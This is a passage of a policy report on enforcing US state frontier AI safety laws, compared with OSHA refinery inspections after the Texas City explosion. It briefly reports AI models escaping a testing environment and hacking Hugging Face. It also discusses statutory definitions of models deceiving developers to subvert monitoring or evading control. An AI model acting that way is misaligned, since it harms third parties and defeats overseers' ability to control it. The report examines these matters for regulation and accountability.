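# Enforcing Published Safety Frameworks Under Frontier AI Laws

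## What the laws require and who enforces them

Frontier AI safety laws are US state statutes that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The statutory term is "frontier AI framework", defined as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

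Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework later that year. A typical framework identifies a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, describes tests that would reveal it, and commits the company to certain safeguards once a model has it. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but added that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

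SB 53 made publishing a safety framework compulsory, but each developer still writes its own, and the law binds the developer to what it wrote. Anyone enforcing the law therefore has to establish whether a company adheres to its own framework. Because frameworks differ, the same conduct can comply with the law at one company and violate it at another.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

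All three states define the covered models by computing power and the covered companies by revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by counting each round of training separately. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

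Only large frontier developers, a category defined partly by revenue, must have a framework. Revenue is a rough measure of the ability to cause harm, because a well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and nothing yet on sale would not need a framework. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. It acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks, and SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

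"Catastrophic risk" is a narrower term than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
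- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A framework therefore does not have to address many familiar complaints about AI, such as bias or loss of privacy, although a developer may choose to include them.

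### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The bill's official digest mentions only writing, implementing and publishing. The operative section adds "comply with", which probably matters. A company could set up a review process, and in that sense implement its framework, then skip the review for one hurried release. The duty to comply makes it hard to argue that having the process was enough.

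The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Four concern risk: the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations based on risk assessments, the review of those assessments and mitigations before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively internally, and the risks of that internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Four concern the organisation: its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), its response to critical safety incidents, and the internal governance that ensures these processes happen. The other two are the use of national, international and industry standards, and the criteria for updating the framework.

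The developer chooses the content on each of these subjects. SB 53 contains no capability threshold, compulsory test or minimum safeguard. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test each new model for two weeks before release, while a competitor promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. Both have addressed the subject, but if neither brings in outside testers, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

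The obvious weakness of this design is that it gives a cautious legal department a reason to write vaguely. The case for accepting that weakness is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for this reason. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead writer Scott Singer and co-authors including Ziosi, describes a similar dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. On this account, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the expertise, and has public bodies check their claims.

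Those arguments explain why the legislature did not write the safeguards itself, but they address the worry about vagueness less well. Ziosi lists the proper level of detail in a framework among the choices California still has to make. Some of SB 53's requirements do help. A framework must address all ten subjects to comply, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification.

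Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts about the model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. The developer may put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that companies usually release with a model. The summary of steps taken to fulfil the framework is the most useful part for an enforcer, because it obliges the company to state publicly, for each model, what it did to follow its framework.

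"Deploying" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company does not have to issue a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Its framework must still cover internal use, and it must send the California Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

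- access to, modification of or theft of model weights, without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

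The list is restrictive. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, a gap that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion fits none of the first three descriptions, and the fourth requires deception aimed at the developer itself. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

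The duty to comply with a framework has no such threshold of harm. If a company promises in its framework to contain its models during dangerous tests and then fails to do so, that is a violation even if no one is harmed. An event can therefore be too small to report and still be evidence of a broken commitment. A commitment here is any single statement in a framework that the developer will do something.

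The last main duty is honesty. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. SB 53 exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief that nobody had checked would not qualify.

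The good-faith exception applies only to statements. If an engineer skips a test that the company promised in its framework, and the company then announces, honestly and on reasonable grounds, that it ran all the promised tests, the exception may protect the announcement. The company has still failed to comply with its framework because the test was skipped.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to fine developers. The law separately protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers and covers four failures: not publishing or transmitting a required document, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. Smaller frontier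 developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

### New York and Illinois

Descriptions of New York's law from 2025 are unreliable because the law has changed substantially since then. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to revise it. She signed the amendments, which brought the Act into line with California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and replaces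 it with a new one.

Much of New York's new text matches SB 53 word for word, but one difference could affect every framework case in New York. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework of general aspirations might therefore comply in California but not in New York, though no court has ruled on this. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. The office can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could specify what "in detail" means. Large frontier developers must file a statement with the office disclosing their ownership and contacts, and must pay a share of its costs.

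Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The act keeps California's term "approaches". Unlike the other two states' laws, it also requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this audit the most significant difference between the three statutes.

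| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
| Effective dates | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
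| Enforcing body | Attorney General sues; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General sues; office in the Department of Financial Services administers and makes rules | Attorney General sues; Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
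| Audit duty | None in SB 53 | None | Annual independent audit |

All three states shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In all three, a developer violates the law simply by failing to follow its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly adopted California's list of punishable failures and added failure to obtain an audit. New York and Illinois allow higher penalties for repeat violations.

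Because the laws take effect on different dates, California is the only state that can bring a case against a company for breaking its framework in early December 2026. In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements start in 2028, but the clause on false statements has no date of its own, so it takes effect with the rest of the Act in 2027. A company that already publishes a framework for California could arguably break Illinois law in 2027 by misdescribing its adherence to that framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have one.

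From 2028 a developer will probably publish one framework and be accountable for it in three states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. Each law's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a single departure from the framework could expose the company to enforcement by three attorneys general.

KPMG (2026) warned in August that Executive Order 14365 or the White House's national policy framework for AI might lead to challenges to some state laws or to their preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The states also let developers choose to follow a designated federal standard instead of some or all state requirements. In California and New York, the federal standard can replace only the incident reporting rules, so the framework duty still applies. In Illinois, complying with the federal standard can substitute for complying with the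 whole Act if the standard also requires independent audits that are at least as strict as the Act's.

California is adding to its existing requirements. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill. The same month he signed SB 813, which the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* describes as a framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI systems' safety risks. These assessments examine the technology, unlike the Illinois audit, which checks whether the company obeyed the law. On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards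 and oversight. If those standards become binding, California developers will have to meet some requirements they did not write themselves.

California's Attorney General also sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

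### The European route to a similar duty

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through safety frameworks that companies publish and implement. The European Union creates a similar duty less directly. Its AI Act, a regulation that applies in every member state, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue threshold. The word "framework" comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.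 Companies that sign the chapter commit to writing a safety and security framework, implementing it, keeping it up to date and giving it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show by other means that it meets the Act. In California a departure from the framework is itself a violation, whereas in the EU the binding duties are those in the Act, and a signatory's departure from its framework is evidence that it may have failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission, which gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, receives the full framework from the company. The public may see only a summary, which the Code requires signatories to publish only if doing so helps to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

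## What refinery inspections showed about written programs and practice

US companies had to write and follow their own safety programs long before any law required this of AI developers. Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has enforced a process safety management (PSM) rule at plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Each plant must write and carry out its own program for preventing releases, fires and explosions. The results are unusually well documented for oil refineries, because a fatal explosion in 2005 led to detailed investigations of one company and then to inspections across the industry.

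### How the PSM rule works

The rule, section 1910.119 of Title 29 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), is meant to prevent catastrophic releases of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals, or to minimize their consequences. It is performance-based, meaning that it requires a program but leaves most of the methods to the company.

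The employer first compiles information about the chemicals, technology and equipment in a process, including diagrams of how the pipes, valves and instruments connect. A team then writes a process hazard analysis, which sets out what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it and what would happen if those controls failed. The employer also writes operating procedures, trains its workers and runs an inspection and maintenance program, termed "mechanical integrity" in the rule. Before changing equipment, chemicals or procedures, it must review the effects on safety, which is called management of change. It must also investigate incidents and audit its own compliance every three years.

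Some of these duties come in pairs. OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), a directive to the agency's inspectors, gives the example of piping, where one provision requires written inspection procedures and another requires the inspections themselves. A refinery breaks the rule if it has an excellent procedure but does no inspections, or if it inspects its pipes without a written procedure. SB 53 similarly pairs a duty to write a safety framework with a duty to comply with it.

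The employer's freedom has limits. Its equipment must meet "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The employer may choose published codes or its own internal standards, but it must apply some. When a hazard analysis team recommends a change, the employer must promptly resolve the recommendation and document how. It must also carry out a management of change review even if it correctly believes that a change is harmless. OSHA requires this review because many large accidents followed changes whose dangers the employer had overlooked or wrongly dismissed.

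### The Texas City explosion and the inspection campaign

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes high-octane gasoline components. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet and wrongly showed the level falling. Liquid overflowed into the relief system and shot out of a vent stack. An idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapour. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

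BP had a PSM program at Texas City, but OSHA had rarely examined it. The agency had made one planned PSM inspection there, in 1998. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals, or began with inspections of other companies on the site. Nationwide, federal OSHA carried out nine planned comprehensive PSM inspections in its target industries between 1995 and the explosion, none at a refinery. An official told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the agency's only fully trained and experienced PSM team was in Houston and had three or four inspectors. OSHA also chose where to inspect largely by injury rates, and Texas City's was a third of the industry average. After the explosion, OSHA inspectors found 301 willful violations there, for which BP paid a $21 million fine.

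The Board recommended in October 2006 that OSHA run a national program on refinery vent systems like the one at Texas City. OSHA launched a broader program in June 2007, covering compliance with the PSM rule at refineries in general. It had counted 36 fatal or catastrophic chemical releases at refineries since 1992, more than in the next three industries combined, and those accidents had killed 52 employees. OSHA planned 81 inspections over two years, as Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Launches Campaign Against Refineries' Chemical Releases* (2007) reported, but the inspections took four years.

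### How inspectors compared documents with practice

In the directive for the campaign, OSHA wrote that refineries and large chemical plants typically had "extensive written documentation" on process safety but had implemented it inadequately. It therefore told inspectors to "ensure that employers do what they have committed to do" in those documents. OSHA based its claim about implementation on experience and gave no figure for how often practice fell short. It had made few planned inspections, so its experience was more limited than the confident wording suggests.

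OSHA's earlier comprehensive inspections had been open-ended and could take months. For the refinery campaign, the agency wrote a list of specific questions for inspectors to answer yes, no or not applicable. One question was whether a unit was processing more material than its original design allowed, and whether the company had carried out a management of change review for each increase. The inspector requested the production records, then interviewed the unit's engineers and lead operators to check that every increase had a matching review. The file of completed reviews was not enough on its own, because it would not include an increase that nobody had reviewed.

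Inspectors usually asked for a list and then picked items from it themselves. For example, they chose four hourly workers and one supervisor at random from a list of everyone operating a unit, and obtained their training records. They selected pressure vessels at random from among the oldest, the hottest and those under the highest pressure. OSHA said it did this to limit how many documents a refinery had to produce, but the method also made it harder for a company to hand over only its best files.

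Inspectors also followed a single change through the program. Suppose a refinery has to replace a faulty valve with a different type because nobody makes the old one any more. The new valve may require a change review, new operating steps, training, a welding permit, a safety check before restart and updated diagrams. By OSHA's count, replacing one valve can affect 11 parts of the PSM program. Inspectors would check a sample of these parts to see whether the refinery had done the follow-up work.

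OSHA published a fixed list of questions in the directive, but inspectors also used a second, secret list that the agency kept on its internal network and changed every few weeks. Refineries could prepare only for the published questions.

A "no" normally led to a citation if the inspector could also establish the other elements of a violation, including that the employer knew of the hazard and that it exposed employees to danger. The refinery could respond that it met the rule another way, but it then had to show that its method worked.

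### What the inspections found

Five parts of the rule drew the most citations: process safety information, process hazard analysis, operating procedures, mechanical integrity and management of change. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) describes common violations. Many refineries had inaccurate or outdated equipment diagrams, and some had never checked whether the tags on the equipment matched the diagrams. Many could not document why they had designed their pressure relief systems as they had.

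Unresolved recommendations were a leading cause of hazard analysis citations. Refinery teams had identified hazards and recommended specific changes, such as removing a disused pipe for hazardous materials, but the companies had neither made the changes nor recorded why they refused. Many of these recommendations were more than five years old.

Most of the citations over "human factors", the fit between equipment and the people who operate it, concerned specific problems that the hazard analysis had missed, such as a valve that an operator could reach only by crawling across a pipe rack. Very few resulted from a team leaving the subject out of its analysis altogether. An inspector who only checked that each analysis had a section on human factors would have passed nearly all of these refineries.

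These results support the directive's claim about weak implementation, but much of the paperwork was also wrong, missing or out of date. The typical refinery therefore had problems in its written program as well as in its practice. The ranking of the five depends partly on which questions OSHA chose to ask, so it is a poor guide to how common each failure was.

In 2009 OSHA sent data on the problems to the managers of more than 100 refineries, according to ISHN's *OSHA issues letters to oil refineries stressing process safety (6/15)* (2009). In 2017, when the agency merged the refinery program into a wider one for chemical plants, it referred to 24 significant refinery enforcement cases, the consultancy ABS Group reported.

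### From a written rule to ten trailers

All 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the vent drum. The PSM rule requires a hazard analysis to address where a plant puts its buildings. BP had a written procedure for this, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructed how BP used it.

The refinery studied the locations of all its buildings every few years. Between those studies, anyone placing a new structure, including a trailer, had to carry out a management of change review. If the review checklist showed that a trailer would be within 350 feet of a process unit, the review team had to analyze the location using a workbook from Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. The team had to resolve every action item from the review before the change could go ahead.

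In September 2004, a team filled in the form for a double-wide trailer near the unit that later exploded. They correctly answered that the trailer would be within 350 feet. But none of them had been trained in the workbook, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout instead of the analysis, and measured the trailer's distance from a warehouse. Contractors moved in that November with two action items still open, and the unit's superintendent never approved the change. Early in 2005, BP placed nine more trailers in the same area without any review, although the workbook's instructions were to assess a cluster of trailers as one building.

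BP's policy also required managers to sign a checklist before a restart, confirming that all non-essential staff had left the area. Nobody carried out any of the policy's steps before the March restart.

An inspector who read only the file would have found a form for the first trailer, with a correct answer and a drawing attached. To discover the failure, the inspector would have had to know what the required analysis looked like, ask the team whether they had done it, and count the trailers outside.

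Even full adherence might not have saved the contractors. The refinery required an analysis for trailers within 350 feet but did not prohibit them, and the Board found that its criteria underestimated the harm an explosion would do to people in trailers. That same September, an email from another BP refinery had pointed out limitations in the workbook. The warning reached Texas City's PSM manager but went no further, on the reasoning that the checklist already called for a distance of 350 feet, which the refinery did not enforce.

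### Why the gap lasted

BP's own auditors had already found many of the problems that contributed to the explosion. In 2001 they reported that 9 percent of all hazard analysis recommendations since the PSM rule began were still open, some from 1993. They also found changes that nobody had reviewed and operating procedures that did not match practice. In 2004 they found that a fifth of open action items were overdue, and noted that the refinery had known for about ten years that it lacked engineering documents for many relief valves. The unfinished work included a safety study of the relief system on the unit that exploded.

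These audits lasted a week and focused on management systems rather than on what people did in the plant. This was a weakness, because the PSM rule requires audits to verify that the company follows its procedures. But the auditors still found enough to justify action, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board described the typical response of BP's managers as "too little, too late", so better audits would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on them.

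The refinery's records made its program look better than it was. A trainee signed off startup tasks on his trainer's orders without knowing whether anyone had done them. Managers certified the startup procedure every year as current and complete, although it did not reflect changes to the unit. They also let operators mark steps "not applicable" and use another method without a safety review. The Board did not regard the operators as reckless. They had found ways to avoid running the tower too low, which could damage a furnace, but the procedure did not make them equally aware of the danger of overfilling it.

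BP's executives judged safety mainly by injury rates, which count frequent accidents such as falls and reveal little about the risk of an explosion. At the Board's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, according to a statement quoted by CBS News. It found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, not only Texas City. The panel also warned that a long period without an accident can make people complacent, as they lose their sense of how their safety systems were meant to work.

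BP did not reliably report or investigate safety problems internally. The vent stack at Texas City had released dangerous material eight times before, and BP had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as one of its main risks that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Reports to BP's board and top executives left out three major accidents at the refinery in 2004.

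But executives' ignorance explains only part of the failure. The Board found that they had received warnings about the refinery's condition from 2002 on, including a study linking its problems to years of reduced maintenance spending. They still told the refinery to cut capital spending by another 25 percent in 2005.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The frontier AI laws share the PSM rule's basic design, and the failures at Texas City were not specific to oil. An AI developer could also let its internal procedures fall out of date, approve a release before required tests are finished, or leave an evaluator's recommendation unresolved for years. No comparable inspection campaign has shown how often AI companies do these things, so the refinery record is more useful for deciding what to inspect than for predicting what enforcers will find.

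Disasters are rare in both fields, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA acknowledged that injury rates were a poor way to find plants at risk of catastrophe and promised to change how it chose inspections. Sixteen years later it was still relying heavily on injury rates. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by treating few reported incidents, or few harmful answers to ordinary users, as evidence that a developer controls catastrophic risk. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident makes this mistake more likely, because a regulator may receive no reports for years from a company that is neglecting its framework.

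Companies hold most of the expertise in both refining and frontier AI, and refinery regulators that took this seriously had to hire experts of their own. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared other regulatory systems in 2007, Contra Costa County in California employed five engineers to inspect 48 hazardous sites, each at least once every three years. British regulators sent engineers and other specialists to each of the country's nine refineries every year, for 80 to 150 days. An attorney general's office has lawyers and investigators, but it would probably need outside specialists to recognize that a developer, like the trailer team, had replaced a required analysis with something irrelevant.

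The analogy is weakest on technical standards. If a refinery has not defined when its equipment is unsafe, OSHA can apply the limits in recognized engineering codes. Frontier AI has no codes as settled as those for pressure vessels and relief valves, so an enforcer who finds a vague promise in a framework has much less to judge it against. Exact wording therefore matters more in an AI framework than in a refinery's program.

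Established codes can also help companies contest citations. In 1992 OSHA cited Amoco over a vent drum and stack at Texas City similar to the one that later failed. It withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design was consistent with industry standards. AI has no settled codes for enforcers to fall back on, but this also means developers cannot use Amoco's defence.

AI also changes much faster than refineries do. The Texas City vent system's design dated from the 1950s. BP renewed its hazard analysis of the unit every five years and audited its PSM program every three. OSHA could spend four years on its campaign because the refineries would still be there at the end. A developer may replace a model and its safeguards within months, so an enforcer who arrives a year later may have nothing to observe except records. Management of change is probably the part of the PSM rule that suits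 AI best, because changes, rather than set dates, trigger its reviews. New and modified models trigger SB 53's transparency reports in the same way.

Only a handful of companies build the largest AI models, whereas the United States had between 144 and 203 refineries, depending on the definition, and about 15,000 sites under a related chemical safety rule. A regulator with a modest staff could therefore examine every one of these developers each year, much as the British did with their refineries. But OSHA could learn from patterns across dozens of inspections and share the results with the whole industry without singling anyone out. With so few AI developers, a regulator would have little basis for deciding what normal practice looks like, and even anonymous findings may be easy to trace to one company.

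The most promising difference from refineries is that many AI safeguards are software and can leave digital logs. Refinery inspectors sampled five relief valves because checking every one would have taken too long. If an AI law's enforcer had access to complete logs, it could in principle check every test run, or every time someone opened a file of model weights.

Texas City is a reason not to rely on this too much, because the refinery also had digital logs. The startup procedure called for filling the tower until the gauge read 50 percent, or about six and a half feet. The control system's data covered 19 startups over five years, including the fatal one. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Managers had access to these data, but engineers and supervisors told investigators they were unaware of the deviations. BP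 had a program to flag unsafe operating conditions, but it was not fully working and did not detect high levels in this tower.

The records could also be wrong. Maintenance staff could close a job in the computer system without having done the work. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge recorded about 8 feet of liquid in a tower that contained 158 feet. Logs from an AI safeguard could be wrong in the same ways if staff can mark a test complete without running it or if a monitoring system misses behaviour it is supposed to record.

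## Turning a framework into commitments that can be tested

Anyone enforcing SB 53 needs yes-or-no questions like those OSHA gave its refinery inspectors, but has to write new ones for each company's framework. This means breaking the framework into individual commitments and working out what would show whether the company had kept each one.

### Choosing the document

Some developers have two frameworks, and the law may bind them to only one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the compliance document as significantly thinner and says it sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas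 Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. It designated a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI wrote in the new document that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how it governs deployment. A court might therefore treat parts of the *Preparedness Framework* as binding too.

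An enforcer should extract commitments from both documents and note the source and version of each. It also needs dated copies, because it has to judge a company's conduct in February by what the company had published by then.

### Splitting sentences into commitments

For each commitment, the enforcer lists the trigger, the person responsible, the action, the deadline and the record the action should leave. One sentence often contains several commitments. OpenAI, for example, promises that when it makes a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework, it will present the update to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, and will publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Each promise needs its own entry because OpenAI could publish on time without presenting the update to either body.

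An enforcer can use the blanks in an entry to work out what to ask. OpenAI promises to assess the adequacy of its framework at least once every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect. The first assessment is therefore due around 1 January 2027 and would not be overdue in early December 2026. But OpenAI does not say who must complete the assessment or promise to publish it, so an enforcer would have to ask who is responsible and where the result will be.

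Many sentences in a framework describe what the company does instead of promising that it will do it. For example, OpenAI writes that it protects model weights with encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging. Arguing that such sentences are only descriptions would be a weak defence, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their documented protocols. If descriptions did not count, large parts of most frameworks would not be binding.

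The verbs need close attention because a company that says it "may" do something has not committed to doing it. In one sentence about unreleased models, OpenAI states that access "is rate limited and subject to monitoring" and that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged". An enforcer can demand evidence that OpenAI monitors people's use of these models, but OpenAI would not breach that sentence by failing to log who granted them access.

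*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) applies a more formal version of this exercise to OpenAI's older framework. It examines which actions the framework demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, and concludes that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices. An enforcer can use these categories to check its own list, because a statement that only allows an action is not a commitment to take it.

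### Sorting commitments by how to test them

Once the commitments are separate, an enforcer can sort them into those it can test from public documents, those it can test only with the company's internal records, and those too vague or discretionary to test. The table does this for promises made by three developers. The Google and xAI entries follow Gallagher's account of those companies' frameworks.

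| Commitment | Trigger | Responsible | Action and deadline | Record | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: explain changes to the framework | Material update | Legal department oversees | Publish changes and reasons within 30 days | Changelog | Public documents |
| OpenAI: show changes to the boards | Material update | Nobody named | Present the update; no deadline | Board papers and minutes | Internal records |
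| OpenAI: assess the framework | Passage of time | Nobody named | Complete an assessment every 12 months | Dated assessment | Internal records |
| Google: evaluate updated models | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | The company | Run evaluations | Test results | Internal records |
| xAI: limit on dishonesty | Model lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, an honesty test | The company | Do not deploy the model | Test score | Public documents, if xAI publishes the score |
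| OpenAI: outside experts | None | Nobody named | "May solicit and obtain input" | None | Too discretionary |

xAI's limit looks like the easiest of these to enforce, but it still produced a dispute. A week after xAI published the limit in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so this broke no law. It does show that a precise number is little help if the company has not made clear which models it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. That would make Anthropic's commitments easier to test, provided it also defined their scope.

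Google's promise has the opposite problem, since its trigger depends on the words "meaningful" and "material". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Most people would call that increase material. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first answered that those for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. The public scores are strong evidence that the commitment was triggered, but only Google's records could show which model it evaluated and when.

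A vague commitment can become partly testable if the company also promises to document its reasoning. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. But it also promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An enforcer can check whether the document exists, whether it predates the release, and whether any of the listed conditions has since occurred, without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

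### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI was treating the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate serious attacks.

A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards this rating requires. One entry requires, "for large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that causes harm by acting on its own against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

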